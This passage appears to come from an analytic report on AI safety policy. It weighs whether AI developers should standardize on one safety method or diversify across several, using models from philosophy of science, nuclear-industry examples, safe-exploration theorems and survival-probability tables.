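These calculations assume the discovery happens, which is hardest to defend when every failure is fatal. Anyone still alive after the first round has seen no developer fail, so all five methods have the same record. If a method is equally likely to have a failure probability of 5% or 15%, one round without a failure raises the chance that it is the 5% kind from 50% to only 53%. Developers would have to learn from near misses or from separate tests. Plaut and colleagues include a similar limit in their model. The learner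 never observes the probability of catastrophe, though they allow that people may sometimes detect close calls.

If a catastrophe requires all five developers to fail, the mix carries less risk and provides more information. In the running example, some but not all developers fail in about 33% of rounds under the mix, compared with 4.5% under standardization. In those rounds, the surviving developers can study the failures.

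### Finding and repairing flaws in a shared method

Standardization can also help developers learn. Suppose that each developer using a flawed method has a 20% chance per round of noticing the flaw before it does harm. If five developers use the method and look independently, the chance that at least one notices rises to 67%, and the same repair then works for all of them. The gain is smaller if they all run the same tests, because they may all miss the flaw.

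French nuclear plants provide a real example. ASN's *Stress corrosion phenomenon detected on the safety injection system*, a notice from France's nuclear regulator, says that the electricity company EDF found unexpected cracks in pipes at the Civaux 1 reactor in 2021. EDF decided to shut down reactors of similar design as quickly as possible. World Nuclear News' *Regulator approves EDF's plan for checking corrosion issues* reports that checks found similar defects at Civaux 2 and Chooz B2, and stress corrosion at Penly 1, a reactor from another series. It also reports that EDF had closed 12 reactors for investigation or repair. According to EDF's *Universal Registration Document 2022*, EDF examined more than 112 pipe samples that year, developed a new ultrasound inspection and adopted a repair strategy.

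Because many French reactors share a design, cracks in one gave EDF a reason to check the others. The shared design also made the problem expensive. ASN wrote in its report for 2022 that the cracking affected a large percentage of the reactors and showed how a generic fault could threaten the electricity supply. EDF could accept the expense because it found the cracks in an inspection and could switch the reactors off. AI companies would benefit from similarity in this way only if they noticed a flaw in time and were willing to stop using their systems while they fixed it.

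If standardization also leads to the 2% method after one round, the mix never catches up. At six rounds, survival is 82.7% under standardization and 59.0% under the mix, and the ratio between them stays the same from then on. Developers who standardize can take up to five rounds to find the 2% method and still stay ahead permanently. If they instead find a method with a U of 4% after one round, the mix takes 18 rounds to overtake them.

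One advantage of a mix of methods is that companies' results can be compared. If every company uses the same method and near misses are common, that could mean either that the method is poor or that the problem is hard. If companies use different methods and one has far more near misses than the others, its method may be the cause, although differences in staff and models could also explain the gap.

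### Why research communities benefit from disagreement

Philosophers of science have studied a similar choice, in which researchers can all pursue the most promising approach or divide their efforts. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. X-ray crystallography is more promising than guesswork and model-building. If each chemist chooses the more promising method, nobody tries the other, and the community fails if only the other one works.

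In one version of the model, n chemists using method i succeed with probability

p_i(1 − e^(−kn)),

where p_i is the method's chance of success with unlimited effort and k measures how quickly extra workers help. Kitcher assumes, to keep the algebra short, that the two methods can't both succeed. The number of chemists who should use method I is then

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k,

where N is the total number of chemists. Some should use method II whenever ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN. That happens when there are many chemists, when methods respond quickly to effort, or when the two are almost equally promising.

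For example, let p₁ be 60%, p₂ be 30%, k be 0.1 and N be 20. If all twenty chemists use method I, they have a 51.9% chance of success. If thirteen use method I and seven use method II, the chance is 58.8%. The seven help more on the weaker method because the stronger one already has thirteen chemists, and each additional chemist on a method adds less than the one before.

Kitcher also asks whether selfish motives could produce a good division. Suppose the discoverer wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to be the discoverer. In the example, if the chemists care only about the prize, eighteen end up on method I and two on method II, which gives a 55.5% chance of success. This is better than if they all chose the stronger method, but worse than a planner could achieve. AI companies that compete for customers might spread across safety methods for similar reasons,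 even without a regulator.

The philosopher Kevin Zollman added learning over time. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) describes the basic model. Doctors choose between an old drug that works 50% of the time and a new one that works 50.1% of the time, but they don't know whether the new drug is slightly better or worse. In each round, every doctor treats 1,000 patients with the drug that seems better to that doctor, then updates by Bayes' rule on the results they can see. If all the doctors come to favour the old drug, nobody collects more evidence about the new one, so the mistake becomes permanent.

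Zollman compared groups in which everyone sees all the results with rings in which each doctor sees only the results of two neighbours. The fully connected groups agreed sooner but were more often wrong, because one unlucky batch of results could lead everybody to give up the better drug. In a ring, some doctors would not see that batch and would keep testing. The same benefit appeared in a later version of the model when doctors began with strong opinions that were hard to change. Zollman concluded that a community needs to stay diverse for a while and then abandon that diversity.

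Rosenstock and colleagues reran the simulations with a wider range of values. With ten doctors, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new drug worked 51% of the time and vanished at 52.5%. It also shrank with more doctors or more patients per round. Limited communication therefore helped only when the evidence was scarce and the options were hard to tell apart. Pöyhönen (2017) similarly found, in a different model, that diverse ways of searching helped a scientific community only if its problems were difficult enough.

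The need for temporary diversity was more robust, holding in all the models Rosenstock and colleagues discuss. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many things that help teams solve problems, from stubborn members to sparse networks, work by maintaining temporary diversity. But Rosenstock and colleagues point out that hiding data is a poor way to preserve diversity. A community can instead encourage some members to keep exploring, or require more evidence before it settles a question. AI companies could likewise share all their safety results while agreeing to keep studying several methods.

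### When an experiment can be fatal

In Kitcher's model, a method that doesn't work wastes the time of the people who use it. The community needs only one success, so trying more methods improves its chances. But if one AI failure is enough for catastrophe, using more methods across dangerous systems adds more ways to fail. Kitcher's argument therefore still supports dividing researchers between methods, but it doesn't support dividing dangerous systems between them.

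Slower learning also leaves more time for a catastrophe. In one set of simulations with 100 doctors, Rosenstock and colleagues found that the fully connected group chose the better drug 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds on average, while the ring chose it every time but took 1,977. If each round carried a 0.1% risk of irreversible catastrophe, the chance of surviving that long would be about 98% for the connected group and 14% for the ring, so the ring's accuracy gain of less than one percentage point can't justify the delay.

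In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove a starker result about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trying actions. They consider an agent guaranteed to become optimal eventually in any environment that a computer could simulate. Such an agent can never stop exploring, because the environment might contain something better that it has not tried. If no course of action gives almost the maximum reward forever, the agent will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or lose the ability to reach the situations that could destroy it. Cohen and colleagues count the second outcome as incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world could avoid every such situation only by losing much of what it can do.

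The theorem shows that methods designed for recoverable mistakes can be dangerous when mistakes are permanent. Many standard guarantees in the field assume that an agent can always return to an earlier state. The theorem does not mean that a brief period of diversity would be fatal, because AI companies don't explore forever.

*The Survival Bandit Problem* (2022) reports a less extreme result for gamblers who choose between slot machines and can be ruined. A strategy that explores a lot always ruined more gamblers than a cautious one. When the machines paid very little on average, the difference was 35 percentage points, and the cautious strategy performed much better. When they paid more, the difference fell to 11 points, and the exploring strategy performed better overall. But performance here is measured by winnings, so large gains for the survivors can make up for ruined gamblers. If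 the goal is survival, exploration can help only by making later rounds safer, as in the model of repeated rounds.

Cohen and colleagues and Plaut and colleagues both propose that a learner should ask a mentor for help instead of trying dangerous actions. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a learner that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one. Such a learner can become nearly as safe as the mentor over the whole period, however, if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn and an action that is safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones.

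*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) builds on this model and also requires the learner's total shortfall compared with the mentor, not just its average per round, to approach zero. Neither result helps much if the mentor is unsafe. For AI developers, the nearest thing to a mentor is a group of human experts, and nobody knows whether they could recognise a safe way to build systems more capable than themselves.

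### Testing several methods before adopting one

Developers can get much of the benefit of diversity without using different methods on dangerous systems. The table compares four policies over six rounds, using the same risks as before. In the last column, the first round uses weaker systems, and nine in ten of its failures are survivable.

| Policy | Survival if every round is dangerous | Survival if the first round uses weaker systems |
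|---|---|---|
| Mix throughout, with no learning | 7.7% | 11.4% |
| Shared method throughout, with no learning | 58.6% | 63.5% |
| Mix for one round, then the better method | 59.0% | 87.2% |
| Shared method for one round while separate tests find the better method | 82.7% | 89.6% |

Moving the experiment to weaker systems makes it a clear improvement, whereas before its expected gains only equaled its expected losses. It is better still to keep using the shared method and test the alternatives separately, provided that the tests add no risk and developers learn as much from them as from real use.

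Tests can also supply far more data. Researchers need about 430 trials of each method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 5% and a 10% failure rate at the usual 5% significance level. That would take 430 rounds if each company used its own method on one dangerous system per round. Developers can run that many trials of weaker systems quickly, as Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs suggests.

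However, the best method for weak systems may not be the best for dangerous ones. Plaut and colleagues argue that, after leaving the laboratory, sufficiently general AI systems will inevitably meet new situations, in which machine learning models often behave unpredictably. Suppose the method that does best in the tests has a U of 2% per round if the results carry over to dangerous systems and 20% if they don't. The third policy, with a weaker first round, then beats using the shared method throughout only if the results have more than a 57% chance of carrying over. Developers could improve that chance by repeating the comparison as systems become more capable and checking whether the ranking changes.

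*Standardization, Diversity, and Learning in China's Nuclear Power Program* (Rothwell, 2001) examines a similar plan in another industry. Around 2000, China was buying reactors from Chinese, French, Canadian and Russian suppliers, partly because of how it financed them. Rothwell suggests that this variety could be a sensible first stage of experimentation if China later standardized on one design. But China would need a programme to learn as much as possible from the different reactors, and might need to operate the plants under construction before choosing a standard. If it chose before running them, it would have paid for several designs without learning how they compare in operation.

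Another compromise is for one developer to try a new method on dangerous systems while the others keep the old one. In the earlier example of a single switch to a better method, U rose from 14.1% to 15.0%. If everyone follows in the next round, U drops to 10.5%. The chance of surviving both rounds is then 76.1%, compared with 73.7% if nobody switches and 80.1% if all five switch at once. A trial by one developer therefore makes sense only if it could reveal problems with the new method that tests would miss but that people could survive.

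A period of testing can still end in the wrong choice. *Tortoises and Hares* (Cowan, 1991) models a central authority that decides which of several competing technologies people adopt. This raises the expected value of the outcome, but one technology still comes to dominate, and it may not be the best. A standards body for AI would face the same risk, particularly if companies stopped studying the alternatives once it had chosen. It could reduce that risk by continuing to fund tests of methods that no company uses, and by deciding in advance what results would make it change the standard.
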